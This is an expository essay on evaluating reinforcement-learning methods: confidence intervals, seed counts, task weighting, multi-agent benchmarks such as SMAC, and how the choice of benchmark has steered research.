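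They propose choosing the weights through a game. One player picks an algorithm to maximise the total score, and an opponent picks the task weights to minimise it. For the table above, the opponent gives the maze a weight of 4/7 and jumping 3/7. Both methods then score 0.643, so neither can come first merely because the designers included more tasks like the one it does best on.

This weighting protects against a biased collection of tasks, but its weights may not match anyone's needs. A company whose robots spend 90% of their time in mazes should give mazes a weight of 90%. Researchers should choose the weights, or the rule that produces them, before the test.

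### How intervals and profiles work

Agarwal and colleagues recommend putting an interval around every overall score with a method called the stratified bootstrap. For 26 games with ten runs each, it works like this:

1. For each game, draw ten scores at random from its ten runs, allowing repeats.
2. Calculate the interquartile mean of the 260 drawn scores.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the results. The rest span the 95% interval.

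The procedure assumes nothing about the shape of the score distribution, but it can only reuse scores already collected. If none of the ten runs failed, no resample will contain a failure. In their tests on Atari 100K, the intervals were about right with ten runs per game and too narrow with three. The intervals also apply only to new runs on the same games. To support a claim about new games, the analysis has to treat the game as the unit of sampling, as with the robot-arm tasks.

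A paper that compares two methods should report the interval for the difference between their scores, because the methods can differ even when their separate intervals overlap. Suppose one scores $0.50 \pm 0.10$ and the other $0.66 \pm 0.10$ in independent runs. These intervals overlap, but the difference is about $0.16 \pm 0.14$, which excludes zero.

A performance profile avoids choosing a single average. It plots the share of runs that score above each threshold $\tau$:

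$$\hat F(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of runs with a score above } \tau}{\text{number of runs}}$$

If the eight scores above come from eight runs, the curve is at 7/8 for a threshold of 0, 4/8 for 0.5 and 1/8 for 1. The score of 12.5 can move the curve by at most 1/8 at any point, and failures stay visible at the left-hand end. When one method's curve is higher everywhere, the choice of average hardly matters, but the curves often cross. On Atari after 200 million frames, for example, IQN had more runs than Rainbow above twice the human score, but Rainbow did better at lower thresholds.

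To see how much chance affects published results, Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times on each of the 26 games in Atari 100K and drew small samples from those runs. They conclude that researchers would need 50 to 100 runs per game to compare median scores, while most papers had used three to five. Medians from two sets of 100 runs of the same algorithm could still differ by 20%. With the interquartile mean, they could detect the same improvements using far fewer runs.

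They also checked claims of improvement on Procgen by estimating how often the newer method beats the older one on a randomly chosen game. For many of these claims, the estimate was only 50–70%. The claims can still be true, because a method can be reliably better on average and still lose a third of such comparisons. But a reader who sees only "outperforms" would probably expect a higher percentage.

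### Thirty-seven million training runs

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, doubt that better statistics can make benchmarks reliable when there are few runs. They ran each of eight standard algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small environments, such as Mountain Car, pole balancing and grid worlds, for a total of roughly 37 million runs. They treated the results as the true values. They then simulated 1,000 experiments at each of six sizes, from 10 to 1,000 seeds per pair of algorithm and environment, and checked how often the 95% bootstrap intervals missed the true values.

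The target was a failure rate of at most 5%. The paper gives two different accounts of how many seeds this takes, one in the main text and one in the caption of the figure that plots the failure rates:

| Weights | Average width at 100 seeds | Seeds needed, main text | Seeds needed, caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.150 | More than 100 | At least 50 |
| From the game, for tasks and reference algorithms | 0.183 | More than 10 | At least 10 |
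| From the game, for tasks only | Not stated | Not stated | At least 100 |

The text may have taken its figure for equal weights from the caption's third case. Either way, the usual three to five seeds are far too few for these intervals, and planning for 100 is safer. The threshold in the middle row is low because those intervals were so wide that they rarely failed, but they also couldn't separate the algorithms.

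Most aggregate scores lie between 0 and 1, so a width of 0.150 is large. Jordan and colleagues conclude that finding the best algorithm can take hundreds or thousands of seeds per pair, unless one algorithm dominates on every task.

For small environments, this takes a lot of computing time but is possible. A thousand seeds for every pair comes to 112,000 runs, which at five minutes each would take about nine hours on 1,000 processors. But for Atari, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that five runs on each of more than 50 games would take over 1,000 days on one graphics processor. At that rate, 100 runs per game would take more than 50 years for a single algorithm.

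The two papers set different requirements for an experiment, which explains much of their disagreement. Jordan and colleagues wanted to rank eight algorithms with all the confidence intervals correct at once, so they divided the permitted error by 112, the number of pairs. This makes each interval nearly twice as wide as an ordinary 95% interval. They used a mean, so the failures counted. Their algorithms also drew some hyperparameters at random, which adds variation that a tuned method wouldn't have.

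Agarwal and colleagues ask for less. Ten runs on each of 26 games can support a claim that one tuned method has a clearly higher interquartile mean than another on those games, but not a ranking of eight similar methods or a claim that failures are rare. Despite the 2024 result, I would still report intervals when runs are few, since a wide interval at least shows that the estimate is uncertain.

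Jordan and colleagues would rather spend much of the effort on experiments about how a method works. In one, agents explored a grid of four rooms, and those that began some episodes in places they had rarely visited improved their policy across more of the grid, including places seldom reached from a normal start. The experiment took 100 runs per method in a tiny environment, and it gives a reason for the benefit, which a score alone could not. Finding out whether the same happens in a large game still takes a benchmark.

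### A protocol for cooperative teams

Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, examined 75 papers from 2016 to 2022 on cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning. A third had no proper measure of uncertainty. Many left out how often the agents were tested or for how many episodes. About 40% of the papers from 2021 included no test of which part of a new method caused the improvement.

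Papers published different scores for QMIX on the same SMAC map even when they used the same game version and training time and reported the same settings. The choice of maps also affected the results, as the choice of games does with Atari. QMIX led VDN, a simpler method, across 14 maps, but not on a subset of six.

Their protocol sets defaults for most of the decisions in this section:

| Decision | Default |
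|---|---|
| Tasks | A fixed set chosen by the environment's designers, and preferably more than one environment |
| Tuning | The same computing budget for every method, baselines included |
| Training runs | 10 per method and task |
| Training length | 2 million steps for off-policy methods, 20 million for on-policy ones |
| Tests during training | 32 episodes every 10,000 steps |
| Final test | 320 episodes with the best policy found during training |
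| Summary | Interquartile mean and optimality gap with bootstrap intervals, plus performance profiles |
| Publication | All settings, code and raw scores |

Off-policy methods such as QMIX can reuse old experience, while on-policy methods such as MAPPO need fresh data from their current policy. With a fast simulator, giving on-policy methods ten times as many steps makes training times roughly equal, but a comparison between the two kinds at these defaults can't support a claim about sample efficiency.

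The training lengths and test intervals come from common practice, mostly on SMAC, so other environments may need different ones. Testing the best policy instead of the last one is reasonable if you will keep the best saved copy. But it hides when a method learns well and then collapses, so the learning curve should appear next to the final score.

The protocol also calculates the interval for each task from the test episodes. Thirty-two episodes with one trained team show how much that team's results vary, but not what another training run would produce. For a claim about the algorithm, each training run should count as one data point, which gives ten per task instead of 320.

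Its normalization sets the worst return among the compared methods on each task to 0 and the best to 1, so a method's score depends on which others are included. If three methods earn returns of 5, 10 and 15, the middle one scores 0.5. Adding a fourth that earns 25 lowers that score to 0.25. Normalized scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both use the same minimum and maximum returns for each task. Where a task has a natural scale, such as a win rate from 0 to 100%, using that scale is simpler.

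## Judging how the choice of benchmark has steered research

Even a well-run comparison ranks methods only on the tasks chosen for it. Critics of benchmarking make the larger claim that these choices have influenced which problems researchers study, which methods they develop and which groups can take part. There is good evidence that rankings depend on the choice of tasks and that researchers keep using popular benchmarks after others have shown their faults. It is much harder to show what the field would have done with different benchmarks.

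### Four ways a benchmark could steer research

Reviewers often complain that a paper didn't test its method on a standard benchmark, or didn't beat the best published score on it. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Benchmark Lottery* that researchers respond by making safe choices. Dehghani and colleagues checked the papers with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models, and every one reported results on GLUE, a set of language tasks. This shows how uniform a field can become, although the example comes from outside reinforcement learning and some authors may have used GLUE simply to compare results.

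The computing power a benchmark needs is a second influence. Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues (2023), in *How much can change in a year?*, report that researchers often test on only some of the maps in SMAC, a set of small StarCraft II battles, to save computing time. SMACv2 can also need a lot of computing power because it runs a full video game. They hope that simulators that run on graphics chips will let researchers without large computers repeat experiments. Benchmarks that need a lot of computing power plausibly exclude smaller groups, but this part of the claim has the least evidence.

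Castro argues that as improvements on Atari become harder to obtain, researchers have an incentive to move to benchmarks where progress is easier to show. Gorsane and colleagues found that by 2021 the best published win rate was close to 100% on most of 14 popular SMAC maps. Papers from 2022 used the easy maps less.

Finally, benchmarks don't reward work that their scores don't measure. Explaining why an old method works adds nothing to a table of results, and Castro thinks the focus on performance undervalues such work. Similarly, a test that freezes the policy after training doesn't measure the ability to keep learning.

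These influences can conflict. Reviewers' expectations keep researchers on an old benchmark, while the need for visible gains draws them away from it.

### What 144 papers tested

Jordan and colleagues, whose 2024 paper used 37 million training runs, also surveyed the 2022 proceedings of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They found 188 reinforcement-learning papers and excluded the mainly theoretical ones, leaving 144.

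| Kind of experiment | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the performance of at least two methods | 131 | 91% |
| Changes settings or removes parts of a method | 73 | 51% |
| Tests how a method works | 51 | 35% |
| Gives qualitative examples | 49 | 34% |

A paper could count in several rows. Only 13 papers had no performance comparison, so at least 38 of the 51 that tested how a method works also compared performance. The survey covers one conference in one year, so it can't show whether researchers ran more explanatory experiments before shared benchmarks became common.

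The first row is competitive testing, which means running methods to see which scores higher. Jordan and colleagues call this benchmarking. They contrast it with scientific testing, their term from a 1995 paper by J. N. Hooker for using controlled experiments to learn how a method works.

One of their own experiments shows the difference. An agent explores four connected rooms with two goals. The nearer goal is ten steps away and pays 5, and the farther one is 17 steps away and pays 10. To encourage exploration, the agent receives a bonus for actions it has rarely tried:

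$$\tilde r = r + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}$$

Here $r$ is the ordinary reward, $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. With $\beta = 5$, the first try of an action earns a bonus of 5, equal to the reward for reaching the nearer goal, and the hundredth earns 0.5. With $\beta = 0.3$, even the first try earns only 0.3.

Jordan and colleagues tried six values of $\beta$ and measured how varied the agent's behaviour was. A larger bonus made the behaviour more varied, but the effect faded as the counts grew. At $\beta = 5$, the agent practically ignored both goals until the bonuses had shrunk. When $\beta$ was too low, the agent kept going to the nearer goal and rarely explored beyond it.

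This experiment shows that the right value of $\beta$ depends on the size of the rewards, so someone with another task knows what to adjust. A competitive test with one value of $\beta$ would have shown only whether the bonus worked at that value.

The result comes from a grid small enough for the agent to count its visits. In a larger environment, a neural network would have to estimate how new a situation is, and might do so badly. Jordan and colleagues therefore still want benchmarks to check that an idea works outside a controlled setting. If a laboratory can do only one long run, they suggest saving the agent partway through, continuing briefly with one exploration method, then returning to the saved point and trying another.

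### The benchmark lottery

Dehghani and colleagues argue that a method's success depends partly on whether it happens to suit the benchmarks its field has adopted, which they call the benchmark lottery. Their clearest evidence comes from comparing more than 55 models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks. Six different models ranked first on at least one of the 70 possible subsets of four tasks.

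They also examined RL Unplugged, a benchmark in which agents learn from recorded data. For seven methods, they compared the ranking on each task with the ranking on the whole group of tasks, using Kendall's rank correlation:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The average correlation between the ranking of the seven methods on a single task and their ranking across the whole group of tasks was about 0.49 for 46 Atari games and 0.54 for nine control tasks. Seven methods make 21 pairs, so, ignoring ties, about 16 pairs are in the same order on a typical task as in the whole group, and about five are reversed.

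A single task is an extreme choice, since few papers would report only one. Gorsane and colleagues picked six SMAC maps, two easy, two medium and two hard, which is a common mix in published papers. On these maps, QMIX no longer outperformed VDN, and VDN even seemed to need less experience.

How well a method does on a benchmark also depends on when it is introduced. Over the years, researchers find tricks that work on the benchmark, and later papers copy them. A new kind of method that can't use those tricks starts at a disadvantage, even if it has more room to improve.

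Without a standard benchmark, researchers can choose tasks that suit their method. Dehghani and colleagues see this problem in reinforcement learning and in recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. In one recommender example, the same methods ranked in a different order when papers used a different measure of success.

This evidence shows that different tasks would have favoured different methods, but it doesn't show that researchers choose to work on the methods that score best. MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, had matched more complex methods on shared tests by 2021. Yet only about one in six of the 2022 papers that Singh and colleagues reviewed used it, while QMIX remained a common starting point for new methods. This may be partly because research takes time to reach a conference. But if scores alone determined what people worked on, MAPPO should have spread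 faster.

### Why papers still use SMAC

Ellis and colleagues showed in 2022 that teams of agents can win many SMAC battles without observing them, and released SMACv2 as a replacement. Singh and colleagues reviewed 29 papers from April to December 2022 and found SMAC was still the most popular environment by a wide margin. They hoped researchers would move to SMACv2, but the papers they reviewed came too early to show whether that happened.

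Later papers show that the move from the original SMAC to SMACv2 is incomplete. *Multi-Agent Cross-Entropy Method with Monotonic Nonlinear Critic Decomposition* (2025) uses nine original maps as its only benchmark with discrete actions. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports its main results on six original maps and additional results on SMACv2. *DLM* (2026) uses both versions and follows earlier work in treating each map as a separate task. *STAIRS-Former* (2026) uses SMAC as its main benchmark and calls it a "standard testbed" that is "challenging and realistic". Wu and colleagues use the original SMAC for an additional test of generalization, although they write that it often leads to overfitting and poor generalization.

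Kaplowitz, Obahor and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *MA-JEPA*, give more specific reasons for using the original SMAC maps. Their method learns to predict what each agent will observe next. They chose maps that closely related papers had used so that they could compare results directly. They also point out that whether an enemy survives depends on whom each agent attacks, so a good prediction has to account for every agent's action. Schroeder de Witt was one of SMAC's designers, but the paper doesn't cite SMACv2.

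Their second reason holds even if a team could win without observing anything, because the model still has to predict the combined effect of everyone's actions. The first is also reasonable for comparing methods within one family. Calling SMAC a standard testbed explains why people use it, but doesn't justify using it to show that agents cope with hidden information.

High scores also matter less than one might expect, because researchers can make old maps hard again by limiting training. Kaplowitz and colleagues allowed only 100,000 to 400,000 steps. On the corridor map, their method won 66% of battles after 400,000 steps, while MAPPO and QMIX won none. Other researchers make SMAC harder by training agents on recorded data or by interfering with what the agents observe. Researchers similarly made Atari harder by limiting training to 100,000 steps.

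These six papers are not a random sample. They show that the practice continues, but not how common it is.

### Does continual learning need a benchmark?

In *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue that many agents need continual learning (learning that never stops) after release. In their view, an agent that can't reach the best possible policy but still receives rewards should keep learning from them. In their example, the joint of a simulated pendulum gradually rusts. A policy that has stopped learning fails as friction builds up, while one that keeps learning maintains its performance.

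Behdin and colleagues, citing a 2022 survey, call the lack of benchmarks one of the main barriers to research on continual learning. Existing tests mostly add changes to ordinary benchmarks, for example by switching between Atari games or altering the reward. Behdin and colleagues would like a simulated world so large that a more capable agent always does better and no agent ever finishes learning. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) makes the weaker claim that poor continual learning over long periods may persist partly because strong benchmarks are missing.

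Some examples in the paper by Behdin and colleagues count against a strong version of the argument. Cursor's code-completion system handles more than 400 million requests a day and learns from its users in cycles of 1.5 to 2 hours. After one update, it showed 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Lyft's system for matching drivers with riders also learns during use, and it raised annual revenue by more than $30 million. Both companies could measure success on their own customers, without a public benchmark.

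A university group has no such customers, so the lack of a benchmark may well slow academic work. But there are other obstacles. Neural networks can forget old skills or lose the ability to learn new ones, and Lyft's developers wrote that it is difficult to trust an algorithm that updates itself. How to score agents is also unsettled, because a long-run average can hide differences between them if an early mistake permanently cuts an agent off from part of its environment.

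### What shared tests made possible

Much of the criticism of reinforcement-learning research depends on shared benchmarks. Other groups could show that a retuned Rainbow matched SimPLe because both had played the same Atari games. Researchers could show how little the standard walking tasks required by comparing linear policies with published neural-network scores on those tasks. Gorsane and colleagues could reanalyse SMAC because its designers had released the data from every run.

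Shared tests also help researchers drop weak methods. None of the 2022 papers that Singh and colleagues reviewed used COMA, an early multi-agent method, as a baseline. About a quarter used MADDPG, another early method, down from 35% in earlier years. Singh and colleagues attribute the decline to both methods' poor results on current benchmarks. This steering is probably useful, although a method that does badly in StarCraft battles could still suit other tasks.

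Nguyen sees direct comparison and a clear target as the main benefits of a benchmark, because they let researchers refine methods that improve results and discard the others. Comparison works only if the baselines are good. Dehghani and colleagues cite a study that attributed a decade of stagnation in information retrieval to papers that failed to compare new methods with the strongest existing ones. A clear target also encourages people to exploit the benchmark's weaknesses, and it is hard to separate this effect from the refinement of methods.

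### From games to balloons and language models

In 2020, a Google team reported using deep reinforcement learning to steer balloons in the stratosphere. The balloons can only rise, sink or stay at the same height, so the controller has to find a wind that blows the right way. It used a variant of DQN that learns a distribution of possible returns. Researchers had tested this approach largely on Atari. Marc Bellemare was first author of both the balloon paper and the paper that introduced the Atari environment.

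Atari therefore supplied a tested algorithm and people who knew how to use it. The balloon team still had to build a simulator from weather data and write a reward for staying near a target. The network received information about the wind instead of screen images. Behdin and colleagues note that the team trained the policy in advance and kept it fixed during use. Atari scores could not show whether the simulated winds were realistic enough. Castro says that most, if not all, successful applications of reinforcement learning have needed a team of experts, which suggests that getting a good benchmark result is only a small part of the work.

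OpenAI researchers designed PPO, a policy-gradient method, and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games in 2017. OpenAI later used it to train language models, including InstructGPT in 2022. People compared answers, a second network learned to predict their preferences, and PPO made the language model more likely to give answers that this network scored highly.

Controlling simulated robots and training language models have little in common as tasks. The policy for a simulated Hopper starts untrained and receives a reward at every step, while a language model can already write and usually gets one score for a whole answer. PPO's lead over TRPO on Hopper nearly disappeared when Engstrom and colleagues gave both methods the same code-level details. The benchmarks helped to show that PPO worked on varied problems, but its simplicity and the available code may have contributed as much to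 its adoption as its scores. Some developers of language models later removed PPO's value network, which the robot tests had not shown that language models needed, and compared several answers to the same prompt instead.

These are two well-known successes. Methods that did well on games and then failed elsewhere get much less attention, so we can't infer from these two cases how often a benchmark result transfers.

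### What would test the causal claim

Dehghani and colleagues ask how much progress researchers could have made by putting the same time, talent and computing power into other methods. Nobody can observe that alternative history, and the real one has too many causes to isolate the effect of a benchmark. SMAC, for example, came out in 2019 with PyMARL, a software package that included QMIX and other baselines. Several people helped design both SMAC and QMIX. If many researchers then built on QMIX, SMAC's maps, the ready-made code and the designers' reputation could all have contributed.

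A problem that already interests many people is more likely to get a benchmark, so the number of papers on it might have grown even without one.

A useful comparison would follow two similar fields, only one of which received a new benchmark. Suppose the share of papers using one kind of method rises from 20% to 50% in the field with the benchmark, and from 20% to 40% in the other. The benchmark's estimated effect is then 10 percentage points, not 30. This estimate assumes that the two fields would otherwise have changed in the same way, which is a strong assumption for fields that share researchers and ideas.

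A conference could test the influence of reviewers more directly by randomly assigning some submissions to reviewers who are told not to demand a standard benchmark, then comparing acceptance decisions with those for the other submissions. To find out whether the instruction also changes what people study, the organisers would have to announce it in some research areas and not others, well before the deadline, and follow the papers for several years.

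To study how benchmarks have affected the choice of methods, researchers could give two neglected methods and two popular ones the same development budget on several benchmarks. If a neglected method caught up, lack of effort would partly explain its earlier low scores. Even then, the experiment would not show that a benchmark had caused the neglect.

### Retiring, extending or diversifying benchmarks

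Retiring a benchmark stops researchers from spending effort on tiny gains. Castro objects that researchers can still use a saturated benchmark, such as Atari, for experiments on how a method works. Journals and conferences could stop accepting a high score on old tasks as the main evidence for a new method without discouraging such experiments.

Extending a benchmark keeps the familiar software. An extension can fix particular faults, as SMACv2 and SMAC-Hard do, or add new kinds of task, such as the tests of high-level strategy in *HLSMAC* (2025). But all three keep researchers in StarCraft, and the old version can remain in use alongside them. Extensions may also fix a fault only partly. Tessera and colleagues (2025) consider SMACv2 a significant improvement and found that memory helped a lot on it, but they still see room for tasks that depend more strongly on an agent's history.

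Using several different benchmarks protects against a fault in any one of them. Ellis and colleagues make this point about multi-agent research, where papers at leading conferences most often use a single benchmark. However, each added environment needs tuning and repeated runs, and having more results to choose from makes selective reporting easier. If two methods are equally good and each of five independent benchmarks has a 5% chance of wrongly ranking the new one higher, the chance that at least one does so is $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%. Averaging over all five avoids this problem but favours all-round methods over one that is excellent at a single useful task.

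A sensible compromise for testing a new multi-agent method is to use an extended version of the familiar benchmark and one unrelated environment, choosing both before the experiments start. The original version can stay for comparisons with older methods. Reviewers can also help, without extra computing. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that reviewers treat a benchmark score as a basic check on a new idea, not as a contest it has to win immediately. Some language-processing conferences already tell reviewers not to reject a paper just because it doesn't set a record.
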